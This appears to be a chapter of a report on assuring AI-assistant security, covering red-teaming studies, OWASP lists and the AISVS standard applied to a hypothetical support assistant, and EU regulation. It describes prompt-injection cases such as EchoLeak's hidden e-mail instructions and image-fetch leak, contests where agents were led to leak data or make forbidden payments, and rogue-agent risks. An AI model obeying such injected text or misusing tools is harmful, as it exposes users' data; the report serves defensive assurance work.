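*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, is the most widely cited account of testing whole products. It draws on the company's red teaming of more than 100 products. They advise testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same weakness may be trivial in one product and serious in another. They found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as ones that need access to a model's internals. They distinguish red teaming, which looks for unfamiliar harms, from benchmarking, which measures known ones. Automation helps testers cover more risks, but in their view people still have to judge whether an answer is harmful, especially in other languages and cultures.

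In one case study from Microsoft's "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products", a video-processing product used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media library. A known flaw in that copy could let an attacker make the product's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attack didn't require misleading a model, and a conventional penetration test could have found the flaw. Another of the paper's lessons is that the work of securing AI systems is never complete. Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in the same month that the paper appeared.

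The lessons are based more on experienced judgement than on measurement, and they don't include success rates that a reader could apply to another product. Some have also become dated since January 2025. Leading models now resist simple injections much better, so the failure of a few hand-written attacks is weaker evidence that a product is secure than it would have seemed then. Automated attackers have also improved greatly. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems, so human testers are now needed more to judge harm than to find flaws. And because more products can act through tools, the red team has to check a product's actions as well as its responses.

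In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contestants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried, for example, to get an agent to reveal private data or make a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. The researchers then turned successful attacks into a benchmark and found that nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Because the tools were simulated, the results are better evidence about models in realistic settings than about any company's own controls.

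*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest that is closer to the support assistant's case. The 839 participants sent 208,095 distinct attacks to a simulated e-mail assistant, trying to make it send a message of their choosing. The organisers tested several defences and could see where each attack stopped, because they recorded separately whether the e-mail reached the model, whether it escaped detection, whether the assistant called its sending tool, and whether the recipient and text were the ones the attacker wanted. With similar records, the support company would know how many of its 1,000 hostile e-mails had tested the approval software, and wouldn't credit that software with stopping an attack that a spam filter had removed.

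### What a failed attack shows

"Testers extracted no records" could describe very different tests. One tester might have spent an afternoon pasting 50 published prompts into e-mails. Another team might have spent two weeks on the same system with its source code, its system prompt and a customer account for planting delivery notes. The second team's result is much better evidence. As with the scores in a system card, readers can tell the two results apart only if the testers describe their access, knowledge, effort and ability to adapt.

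Even then, the attacks may have been too weak to succeed against any system. The company can check this by running them against its original design, in which the model chose both the customer and the recipient. If they extract no records from that system either, their failure against the new one is little evidence that it is secure. OWASP's regression harness includes a deliberately vulnerable agent and a hardened one for the same kind of comparison.

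Testers also have to say what they left out. OWASP AI Exchange calls for them to set minimum coverage before they start, and treats a gap in coverage as a finding. For the support assistant, coverage would mean every place where outside text enters (the message, its attachments and the delivery notes) and every place where data leaves (replies, the supplier and the logs). If nobody tested attachments, the testers should say so in the report, because otherwise a manager will probably assume that attachments are safe.

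The testers' independence also matters, because a developer who writes both the filter and the attacks will tend to test what the filter already catches. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires Australian government agencies to reduce bias in testing, for instance by giving testers and developers some independence from each other and keeping formal test data separate from development data.

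### What a test report should contain

The OWASP AI Exchange asks for steps to reproduce each finding, and for success rates where the model's behaviour varies. To judge what the tests show about a deployed system, a reader needs at least the following.

| Item | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim and pass criterion, fixed in advance | No record leaves without approval; one leak is a failure |
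| System tested | Model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters and settings, with differences from the live system |
| Testers | Two outside specialists who report to the security manager |
| Access and knowledge | Source code, system prompt and one customer account; no access to the database |
| Effort | Ten working days; attacks adapted after each failure |
| Attacks | 400 e-mails and 50 delivery notes, each run five times |
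| Results at each stage | How many reached the model, how many it obeyed, how many the software blocked |
| Comparison | The same attacks against the original design |
| Findings | Steps to reproduce each one, its success rate and the possible harm |
| Not tested | Attachments; the supplier's own systems |
| Fixes and remaining risk | What changed, what the testers ran again, and who accepted the rest |

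In this example the company ran each of its 450 attacks five times, for a total of 2,250 attempts. A report that gave only the larger number would exaggerate the variety of the attacks, because repeating an e-mail mostly measures how much the model's answers vary.

A buyer would still have difficulty comparing two suppliers' assistants, because each test report would describe different attacks on a different system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists this among the unsolved problems of system testing and calls for shared reporting standards that allow comparison without removing the context.

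## How far does OWASP guidance provide design assurance?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes free guidance and open-source tools for software security. One of its AI standards is meant for checking systems against a shared set of requirements. Buyers could compare two suppliers' assistants more easily if somebody had checked both against it. Most of OWASP's other AI documents have different purposes.

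The Top 10 lists raise awareness by naming common risks. The AI Exchange, the agentic threat guide and a newer guide to building agents help people analyse threats and design systems. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is for checking that particular controls exist and work, and the AI Testing Guide suggests tests. If a supplier says it "follows the OWASP Top 10", a buyer learns that its staff have probably heard of those risks. The buyer would learn much more from a statement that an outside auditor had checked every AISVS requirement for a given level.

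### The Top 10 for LLM applications

OWASP published the third version of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications in August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. In the 2026 edition, practitioner consensus determines three-quarters of the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents determines the other quarter, according to *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026).

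These are the six entries closest to the support assistant's problems:

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it could mean for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger's e-mail redirects the model |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A customer's record reaches somebody else |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task needs |
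| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A flood of long e-mails runs up the bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A reply invents a refund policy |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software acts on the model's output without checking it |

Excessive agency rose into the top three on OWASP's list of LLM risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The support assistant's original design had all three, since it could send mail to any address, could read every customer's record and acted without an employee's approval. OWASP advises giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. The company did this when it restricted which records the assistant could look up and to whom it could send mail.

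The entries overlap because they describe different stages of an attack. Prompt injection can cause disclosure, and excessive agency and improper output handling are weaknesses that help an attacker achieve it. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved at least three entries: hidden instructions in an e-mail (prompt injection), an image address that the software fetched without approval (improper output handling), and confidential data reaching an outsider (disclosure). A team that worked through only the first five entries might miss the automatic image fetch, because improper output handling is now last on the list.

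A company also can't infer its own risks from the ranking. The list combines opinions and incidents from many kinds of application, and a system that reads no outside text has little exposure to indirect injection, however high that risk ranks. A quick look at the support assistant's data-flow diagram is more informative than whether a risk ranks first or sixth.

### Why does prompt injection have so few recorded incidents?

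If OWASP had ranked the risks by incident count alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low incident count understates the danger.

The 75 per cent weight on expert opinion largely protected injection's position. Suppose that experts and incidents each gave every risk a score from 0 to 100, and that injection scored 100 with the experts and 0 on incidents. Its combined score would be 75. A rival with the maximum incident score would need an expert score *e* such that

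0.75*e* + 0.25 × 100 > 75, which gives *e* > 66.7.

So even the most frequently recorded risk could not overtake injection unless the experts also rated it quite highly. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new edition, project founder Steve Wilson describes the method as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. That description is a little generous, because the experts' view prevailed where it disagreed most visibly with the incidents. Whether the experts were right depends on OWASP's explanation.

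The explanation is plausible as far as it goes. Safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, so good defences can certainly prevent most of the incidents that would otherwise happen. But it also implies something about where the remaining incidents should be. Suppose 1,000 companies run exposed assistants and each faces ten serious attempts a year. Half of the attempts succeed against an undefended assistant and 0.5 per cent against a well-defended one. If 900 of the companies have good defences, the expected numbers of successful attacks are

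- 900 × 10 × 0.005 = 45 at the defended companies, and
- 100 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 at the undefended ones.

Without any defences, the total would have been 5,000, so defences have prevented almost nine-tenths of the incidents, but a small careless minority of companies still produces hundreds. Defences alone could keep injection near the bottom of a public database only if nearly every exposed company were well defended, which seems unlikely. In December 2025, for example, Cline was letting any GitHub user send text to an agent that could run shell commands.

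Other explanations probably account for much of the gap. Victims may not notice a theft when the look-up and the reply both seem ordinary. Researchers often report injection flaws before anyone exploits them, as happened with EchoLeak, and a database of harm may omit these reports. Attackers may still find stolen passwords and conventional phishing easier.

How incidents were classified could also affect the counts. An injected e-mail that makes an assistant leak a record is both an injection and a disclosure. If whoever classified the incidents recorded mainly the harm, some incidents caused by injection would be counted as disclosure or excessive agency instead. Misinformation is more likely to be counted because it needs no attacker, and the person who received the wrong answer can often recognize the error and complain. OWASP notes that misinformation is among the top risks by incident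 count.

OWASP could test its explanation by publishing how well defended the victims were and how many injection attempts companies had blocked. The explanation would be much more convincing if most successful attacks hit companies with weak defences and the other companies had blocked many attempts. For now, the low count gives the support company little reason to lower its own rating of the threat. An exposed assistant would be safer only if the count is low because attackers prefer other methods, and that preference could change as automated tools make injection easier.

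The practical advice doesn't depend on the ranking. OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its output can reach. Wilson, as Constantin summarises him, recommends read-only tools, requests made with the user's own limited permissions, a policy enforcement point between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Several of the project's sponsors also sell security products, so they benefit when buyers take these risks seriously. But the advice is consistent with the research on secure architectures, and a company can follow most of it without buying anything.

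### Lists and guides for agents

OWASP released a separate list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that the older list already included excessive agency but that agents needed a closer look. Hundreds of people contributed, and the expert reviewers included staff from NIST, Microsoft's AI red team and the Alan Turing Institute. Most of the ten entries include an example of an attack or failure.

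| Entry | OWASP's example | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | A hostile e-mail can still mislead the model |
| 2. Tool misuse | Amazon Q | Software fixes the customer and the recipient |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials | The model never holds the database password |
| 4. Agentic supply chain | An exploit of GitHub's tool connector | The company relies on the model's supplier |
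| 5. Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | The agent runs no code, but a parser flaw could let an attacker do so |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory | No memory, though delivery notes persist |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | None named | There is only one agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | None named | Few automated steps follow a reply |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | None named | A misleading draft could fool the employee who approves it |
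| 10. Rogue agents | Replit | The model has little it could misuse |

The list is a useful reminder to look beyond injection. The support company could easily have missed the ninth entry, because its original assistant had no human reviewer to mislead. Adding an approval step introduced a reviewer who could be misled, so the approval screen shouldn't rely on the model's own description of the reply.

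The examples show that most of these failures have happened at least once, but not how common each one is. Unlike the 2026 LLM list, the agentic list has no stated weighting for incidents. SC Media reports that the agentic list's recommended mitigations draw heavily on software supply-chain practice: signed manifests, component inventories, strict lists of permitted tools, sandboxes, and switches for quickly disabling a compromised tool. These matter a lot for an agent that discovers and installs tools while it runs. The support assistant has two fixed tools written by the company's own developers, so restricting which record the look-up returns would protect it more than signing a manifest.

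OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and assurance testing, for single agents and groups of agents. It is for people who build and defend agents, so it is closer to what the support company needs for design work than either Top 10. In an assurance case, though, a guide can only help explain why the company chose a design. The company would still need code reviews and test results to show that its developers had built what the guide recommends.

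The Agent Control Standard covers enforcement while an agent runs, which is the job of a policy enforcement point. Its developers donated it to OWASP's generative AI project, which announced the donation in September 2026 and said it would extend the project's guidance towards practical runtime enforcement. A common standard for enforcement software could spare each company from inventing its own and might make enforcement easier to audit, but the owner would still have to supply the right rules.

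In June, OWASP also introduced a maturity framework for the security of agentic AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it is meant to help organisations close the gap between the agents they deploy and the governance those agents need. Maturity models generally rate an organisation's practices, such as whether it keeps an inventory and trains its staff. Good practices make a secure design more likely, but a well-run company can still deploy a badly designed assistant, and readers of its rating couldn't tell which assistant that was.

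With so many documents, it takes work to find out which ones cover the same risk. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The AI Exchange has also joined an initiative called MOSAIC and contributed a shared taxonomy to it. According to the security training organisation SANS, the taxonomy links terms and controls across the participating standards. Such a mapping can save a company from checking the same control twice for two auditors, but it doesn't add evidence that the control works.

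### The AI Security Verification Standard

AISVS is the OWASP document that comes closest to design assurance. It is a catalogue of requirements that a developer or auditor can check, modelled on the older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications. Jim Manico founded the project. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, according to OWASP:

1. training data
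2. input validation
3. model lifecycle and change control
4. infrastructure, configuration and deployment
5. access control and identity
6. the supply chain for models
7. model behaviour and output control
8. memory, embeddings and vector databases
9. orchestration and agents
10. the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools
11. adversarial robustness
12. monitoring, logging and anomaly detection.

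Many of these won't apply to a given system. The support company didn't train its model, so it can only ask the supplier about the first chapter. Its assistant has no long-term memory or vector database, and its two tools don't use the Model Context Protocol. The chapters on input, access, output, agents and logging matter most. Change control also matters, because the supplier may replace the model without asking.

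Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 contains basic controls for every AI system. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data. OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems likely to face sophisticated attackers. The support assistant handles customers' personal data, so it belongs at Level 2.

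Although OWASP describes the AISVS levels as depths of assurance, a higher level mainly adds controls, whereas a higher evaluation assurance level under the Common Criteria requires evaluators to examine the product more thoroughly. A claim that a product meets AISVS Level 2 could rest on a brief inspection or on a month of testing by skilled outsiders. A buyer who sees that claim therefore also needs to know who checked the product and how.

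A companion research wiki helps with checking all 191 requirements, which it covers on 60 pages. For each requirement, it lists the threats that the control addresses, with known attacks and incidents, and describes how to verify the control, including audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect. It also records gaps, such as immature tools and open research questions. The record of gaps is especially valuable for an assurance case because it gives reviewers a starting list of defeaters.

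OWASP illustrates the standard's wording and numbering with requirement C9.4.3, which reads in version 1.0, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor could check this by comparing the schedule with the creation dates of the assistant's current credentials. The answer would be clear, but its value would depend on the schedule, since replacing credentials once every five years would also meet the requirement. This requirement alone would not have protected Cline, whose staff tried to replace their credentials but deleted the wrong token.

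OWASP locks each published version, but identifiers may change between versions, so it recommends including the version in citations, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". In an earlier draft with 14 chapters, 9.4.3 was about tamper-evident logs and credential rotation was 9.4.4. An assurance case that cited only "C9.4.3" might later seem to contain evidence for a different control.

### Checking the support assistant

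The pre-release draft of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows what a reviewer can find in a real design by applying the standard's requirements. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* confirms that the released chapter covers human approval, tool isolation, agent identity and runtime authorisation, although its wording and numbering have changed since the draft. Another draft chapter, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, covers what happens to a model's output.

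The table applies shortened versions of six requirements from the drafts to the restricted version of the assistant. In that version, the software opens only the verified sender's record, fills in the recipient, and holds every reply written after a look-up until an employee approves it.

| Draft requirement | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes all access decisions, never the model | Software selects the record | Met |
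| Software checks the agent's permissions and those of the person it acts for | A sender can reach only their own record | Met |
| Policies limit the tools an agent uses and the values it supplies | Look-up takes no arguments; software sets the recipient | Met |
| A person approves privileged or irreversible actions | An employee approves replies written after a look-up | Depends on the definition |
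| Approvals cover the exact action and context, work once and expire | A hash covers the recipient and text; approvals have no time limit | Partly met |
| Output can't trigger automatic requests to outside addresses | Replies contain no outside links or images | Met |

The first row most clearly rejects treating a model as a security control. Under the draft, ordinary program code or a separate policy engine has to control access, and the model must have no part in it. If the model states that a user is allowed to do something, the software must still apply its own rules. An instruction in the system prompt to keep customers' data separate would therefore not meet this requirement. The draft's list of controls, Appendix D in the Japanese edition, also says that letting model output override fixed policy decisions is a common mistake.

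An auditor could verify this with a scripted test that asks for Mrs Jones's record during another customer's conversation and claims that an administrator has approved the request. If the look-up tool takes no arguments, neither the name nor the claimed approval can affect which record it retrieves.

A lenient auditor might still have passed the original design on this row, because conventional software technically did enforce access. The database allowed the assistant to read every record, and the model only chose which one to open. The second requirement in the table is harder to interpret so leniently. Under it, the software must check the agent's permissions and the person's delegated permissions separately, and deny a request that fails either check. The original design fails because the assistant could read every record but the stranger who wrote in could not. This requirement addresses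 the "confusable deputy" problem that David C described for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

A company can meet the third requirement and still be insecure. Suppose the company had let the model use the look-up tool freely and added one rule, that replies go only to the sender's address. It would have had a policy on parameter values, and the software would have blocked every violation, so an auditor could mark at least the e-mail tool as compliant. But an outsider could still have asked for Mrs Jones's record and received it. The draft requires "fine-grained" policies, but the auditor needs a threat model to know how fine they must be.

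The draft's examples of actions that need human approval include financial transfers, destructive deletions and "external notifications". Every reply to a customer leaves the company and can't be unsent, so a strict auditor might want approval for every reply, not just those that follow a look-up. That would take an employee more than eight hours a day instead of 100 minutes. The draft left the definition of a high-risk decision to its chapter 14, which the released version doesn't have. The company should write down its own definition and its reasons, because otherwise two auditors could reach opposite results from the same system.

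The fifth requirement, which combines several from the draft, would improve the design. The company's hash covers the recipient and the text. The draft also requires each approval to be tied to the identity of whoever requested the action and to the context in which it will run, for example with a digital signature. Each approval must work only once, which would prevent the bug in which one approval covers two identical replies, and it must expire. Suppose an employee approves a reply on Friday, the mail server fails, and Mrs Jones reports on Saturday that somebody has taken over her mailbox. Without a time limit, the server might send her details to the thief on Monday. The company's own threat analysis did not cover this delay.

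The requirement in the last row would have helped against EchoLeak. Under it, applications that use language models must stop the model's output from triggering automatic requests, such as loading an image. In the support assistant's case, the image would be loaded by Mrs Jones's mail program, not by the company's software, so the requirement, taken literally, might not apply. The company meets the requirement's purpose by removing outside links and images before sending the reply.

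Not every requirement suits the assistant. At Level 1, the draft chapter on output also requires systems to scan each response for personal data and remove it before anyone sees it. If Mrs Jones asks which address the company has on file, this filter could delete the answer she is entitled to. It could also miss a disguised address. The approval rule avoids both problems. The company could reasonably record that it had replaced the filter with a stronger control, but a standard made of individual checks gives an auditor little help in judging the substitution.

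### Threat models and arguments

No chapter of AISVS covers threat modelling. OWASP says the standard is not a governance or risk management framework and does not define how to assess risk. OWASP expects an organisation to choose a level based on the system's risk profile, which requires some thought about threats. But choosing a level takes much less analysis than working out that a customer could hide instructions in a delivery note.

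The preface of the 14-chapter draft explains these limits. Every requirement is meant to address a risk specific to AI and to allow an objective check through testing, inspection or audit. The draft excludes subjective and aspirational guidance. It leaves governance and risk assessment to frameworks such as those from NIST and ISO/IEC, and general application security to ASVS, which the preface says companies should also apply.

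These are good reasons for keeping the catalogue manageable. A document that repeated everything about SQL injection and web sessions would be longer and would soon become inconsistent with ASVS. Objective checks also make a standard useful in a contract. If a contract required "appropriate protection against prompt injection", the buyer and supplier could argue for months about what that meant, but they could settle within a day whether approvals expire.

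But the objectivity rule doesn't explain the lack of a threat-modelling chapter. An auditor can easily check whether a threat model exists, covers every component and has a recent date. An older edition of ASVS, which OWASP preserves in an annotated version, began with architecture and threat modelling and included the item "A STRIDE threat model has been produced". A company could satisfy that item with a poor threat model, but the auditor could still read it and compare it with the system.

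Neither standard may clearly cover the forged-sender attack on the support assistant. The attack needs no prompt injection, so it isn't specific to AI. ASVS covers web applications, but the request arrives by e-mail. A company that applied both standards carefully might still overlook the attack, because the team applying each standard could assume that the other one covered it.

Meeting each requirement separately also doesn't show that the controls are sufficient together. For each control, the wiki lists the threats it protects against. An assurance case must also identify which controls stop each threat in the company's own threat model and explain why they are enough. The company could produce part of this by reorganizing the wiki's table by threat. It would still have to add threats missing from the wiki, such as an old mailing program that can send from the same account, and write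 its own argument that the controls are sufficient.

| What the assurance case needs | OWASP material that helps | What remains for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | AI Exchange; agentic threat guide | Apply them to its own mailbox, database and staff |
| Design | *Securing Agentic Applications V2* | Choose restrictions and give reasons |
| Requirements for AI-specific controls | AISVS | Decide which apply and add its own |
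| Requirements for the other software | ASVS | Cover e-mail as well as web pages |
| Tests | AI Testing Guide; regression harness | Decide what counts as a pass |
| Argument that the controls suffice | Threat lists in the AISVS wiki, in part | Connect every threat to its controls |
| Acceptance of residual risk | AI Exchange's risk analysis | Name the person who accepts it |

One advantage of a checklist over an argument is that it doesn't depend on its user's imagination. The support company's designers wrote a careful argument for their approval step but forgot that approvals should expire. They would probably do best to write the threat model and the argument first, then use AISVS to check for omissions. If they started with the standard, they might treat its 191 requirements as a complete list of what could go wrong.

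The requirements can also save work earlier, while the design is still easy to change. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) recommends using AISVS at this stage, as application security teams have used ASVS to check that designers considered security while they were still building. A developer who has read the requirement that software must make access decisions will probably not write a look-up tool that accepts any customer number. Discovering this problem in a penetration test could mean rewriting the application.

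### Use in audits

AISVS 1.0 is too new to have much of a record. Neither OWASP's description of the standard nor Beard's article cites a completed audit, and there seems to be no published comparison of systems that met it with systems that did not. The recommendations to use it come largely from people who would do the assessments. Blueinfy is a security consultancy, and Beard is a consultant at LRQA, an assurance company that sells penetration testing.

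Beard sensibly suggests using the requirements in design reviews, penetration tests, procurement and audits, starting with the systems where a failure would do most damage. Beard also concludes that AI security is becoming measurable. Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, similarly says in the talk *OWASP AISVS* that the standard builds on the idea that security should be measurable. Beard's conclusion needs some qualification, because an auditor can measure how many requirements a system meets, but that count is not a reliable measure of security. A system that meets 95 of 100 applicable requirements may be less secure than one that meets 80, if one of its five failures lets the model choose whose record to open.

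How long an audit would take is also uncertain. If 100 requirements applied to the support assistant and each took two hours to check, the work would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. That might be reasonable for an assistant with access to every customer's record, but not for one that answers questions about opening hours. Auditors would need to repeat much of the checking if the tools changed, but less if the model changed and the important controls were in conventional software.

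A fairly cheap way to test how objective the requirements are would be to have two auditors independently check the same assistant at Level 2 and compare their results requirement by requirement. They would probably agree on whether credentials rotate on a schedule but might disagree on which e-mails need approval, and OWASP could use those disagreements to improve the wording. To find out whether the standard detects insecure designs, the auditors could also check the assistant's original version, in which the model chose both the customer and the recipient.

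## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

AISVS is voluntary, and as of December 2026 no AI-specific EU law requires the support company to show that its assistant resists attack. The EU's main security duty for AI systems covers only uses classed as high-risk, and legislators have postponed it. The EU's newest cybersecurity law applies to products that companies sell. Most other official documents on AI security are voluntary, and several are still drafts. The binding rules that matter most to the support company come from data protection law, which is older than modern language models.

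### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a system for its own use is therefore a provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

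The Act defines high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Answering customers' e-mail is on neither list, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the support assistant. It would apply to the recruitment software in David C's example, where a candidate hides instructions in a CV.

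The support company could become subject to Article 15 without writing any new software. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer who repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. If job applications arrived in the support mailbox and a manager asked the assistant to rank them, the support company might take on those obligations. For now, its clearest obligation under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, which does not make the system more secure.

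Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which is broad enough to cover prompt injection. It also lists AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The duty therefore applies to the system, but most of the examples concern the model and its training, and none mentions tools or permissions. Finck (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding article for general-purpose models, with the aim of helping people who write standards and benchmarks.

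The provider's evidence is technical documentation, which must describe the cybersecurity measures and include signed, dated test reports. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems, and a national authority may ask for the documents later. An outside body is more likely to be involved when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside inspection, such as a medical device.

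None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Annex III duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment has only postponed them. Raposo is right that a later deadline leaves Article 15 as demanding and vague as it was. But a delay was hard to avoid, because the standard meant to explain the article's security requirements was released for consultation less than three months before the original deadline.

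### The draft standard for Article 15

That standard is prEN 18282, published as a draft in CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write it. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission accepts one and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

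prEN 18282 has not reached that point. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, dates the public consultation from 15 May to 14 July 2026 and shows a formal vote as a later stage. The draft itself warns readers not to refer to it as a European Standard.

The draft is structured more like an assurance case than AISVS is. The provider first describes the system's circumstances, assets and operating context, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It has to link these to one another and to the measures it chooses, and record which risks it accepts. Testing includes red-team exercises, and the provider has to consider what the attacker knows, set acceptance criteria and repeat tests at certain points in the system's life. A support company that voluntarily followed the draft would have to write down most of what its managers need to know about the risk from a hostile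 e-mail.

The draft also lets a provider use another measure if a recommended technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies that measure in the documentation. This is a sensible answer to a problem that an AISVS auditor would face. The support company could try to use this provision to explain why an approval step protects records better than a filter that searches replies for personal data, but it would first have to argue that a good filter is not reasonably attainable.

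Two features make the draft less useful for an assistant with tools. First, it excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow it fully and never consider a forged sender address. According to the introduction, the system also depends on conventional security, which the draft leaves to other standards.

The second is its emphasis on attacks against the model. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but according to its contents list, about one of its roughly twelve pages of measures covers threats to generative AI. Its examples of a confidentiality attack are the extraction of training data, model parameters and system prompts, and do not include the extraction of a customer record that the model fetches with a tool. The words "for instance" show that the list is not exhaustive, but an engineer reading quickly might conclude that the draft covers only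 the model's own secrets.

The definition of data poisoning also includes tampering with data that the system retrieves while in use, so hostile text in a customer's delivery note could count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Using both labels does no harm unless each of the two responsible teams leaves the problem to the other.

### Products and deployments

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning software and connected devices that companies put on the market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Constantin reports that a fuller notification is due within 72 hours, that penalties reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that the rest of the regulation applies from 11 December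 2027. From then on, manufacturers will also have to assess security risks, ship products in a secure default configuration and provide security updates. Most will assess their own products, but some more sensitive categories will need an outside assessor.

Product regulation covers the condition in which a product leaves its maker, while regulation of deployment covers what the buyer then does with it. Suppose a vendor sells the same support assistant to two shops. One lets it open only the record of the customer who wrote in, but the other finds this inconvenient and gives it access to every record. Both have the same product with the same declaration of conformity, but a hostile e-mail can do far more damage at the second shop. The most that product law can achieve here is probably to have the vendor make narrow permissions the default, and the second shop could still widen them.

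The hypothetical support company wrote its own application and doesn't sell it, so it isn't a manufacturer under the Act. It benefits indirectly, because the makers of the mail server and database it buys will have to fix flaws in those products.

The reporting duty is also narrow. A flaw like EchoLeak, which nobody is known to have exploited maliciously, would not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, even in a product the Act clearly covers.

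Regulating products still has a great advantage because one manufacturer's repair protects thousands of customers who could never have found the flaw. Regulating deployments covers decisions that product law misses, but an authority would have to examine each company separately. The AI Act does some of both. It puts most duties on providers, but it classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, and deployers of those systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs.

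The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the law that most clearly applies to how the support company deploys its assistant. It requires any organisation that controls personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, and to be able to show that it has done so. An assurance case would be a good way to show this. If Mrs Jones's record reaches a stranger, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority.

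The GDPR does not mention language models, and "appropriate" is no more precise in it than in Article 15 of the AI Act. Authorities also tend to examine a company's security after a complaint or a breach, when the record has already been stolen. If nobody at the company noticed the theft, the 72-hour period for reporting it would never begin.

### Rules for models

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Under the Act, the most capable models carry "systemic risk", which is presumed for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

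Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The evaluation must include documented adversarial tests. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure, chiefly so that nobody steals or leaks the weights. These duties are binding. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

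Because of the postponement, for 16 months the AI Office can penalise a supplier for inadequate testing of its model, but no authority can use Article 15 against a recruiter whose software follows instructions hidden in CVs.

The support company would learn little about its own assistant even if the supplier complied fully, because the company decides which records the model may open. Under Article 55, most of the evidence also goes to the AI Office. Customers who build on the model are entitled to documentation of its capabilities and limitations, which can help them choose a model.

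These rules still address the right party for risks such as help with building weapons, because no customer's controls would protect the public from those risks.

### American guidance

NIST is working on two sets of guidance that address systems. It renamed both projects because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers may have trouble finding them. The guidance still concerns the same systems.

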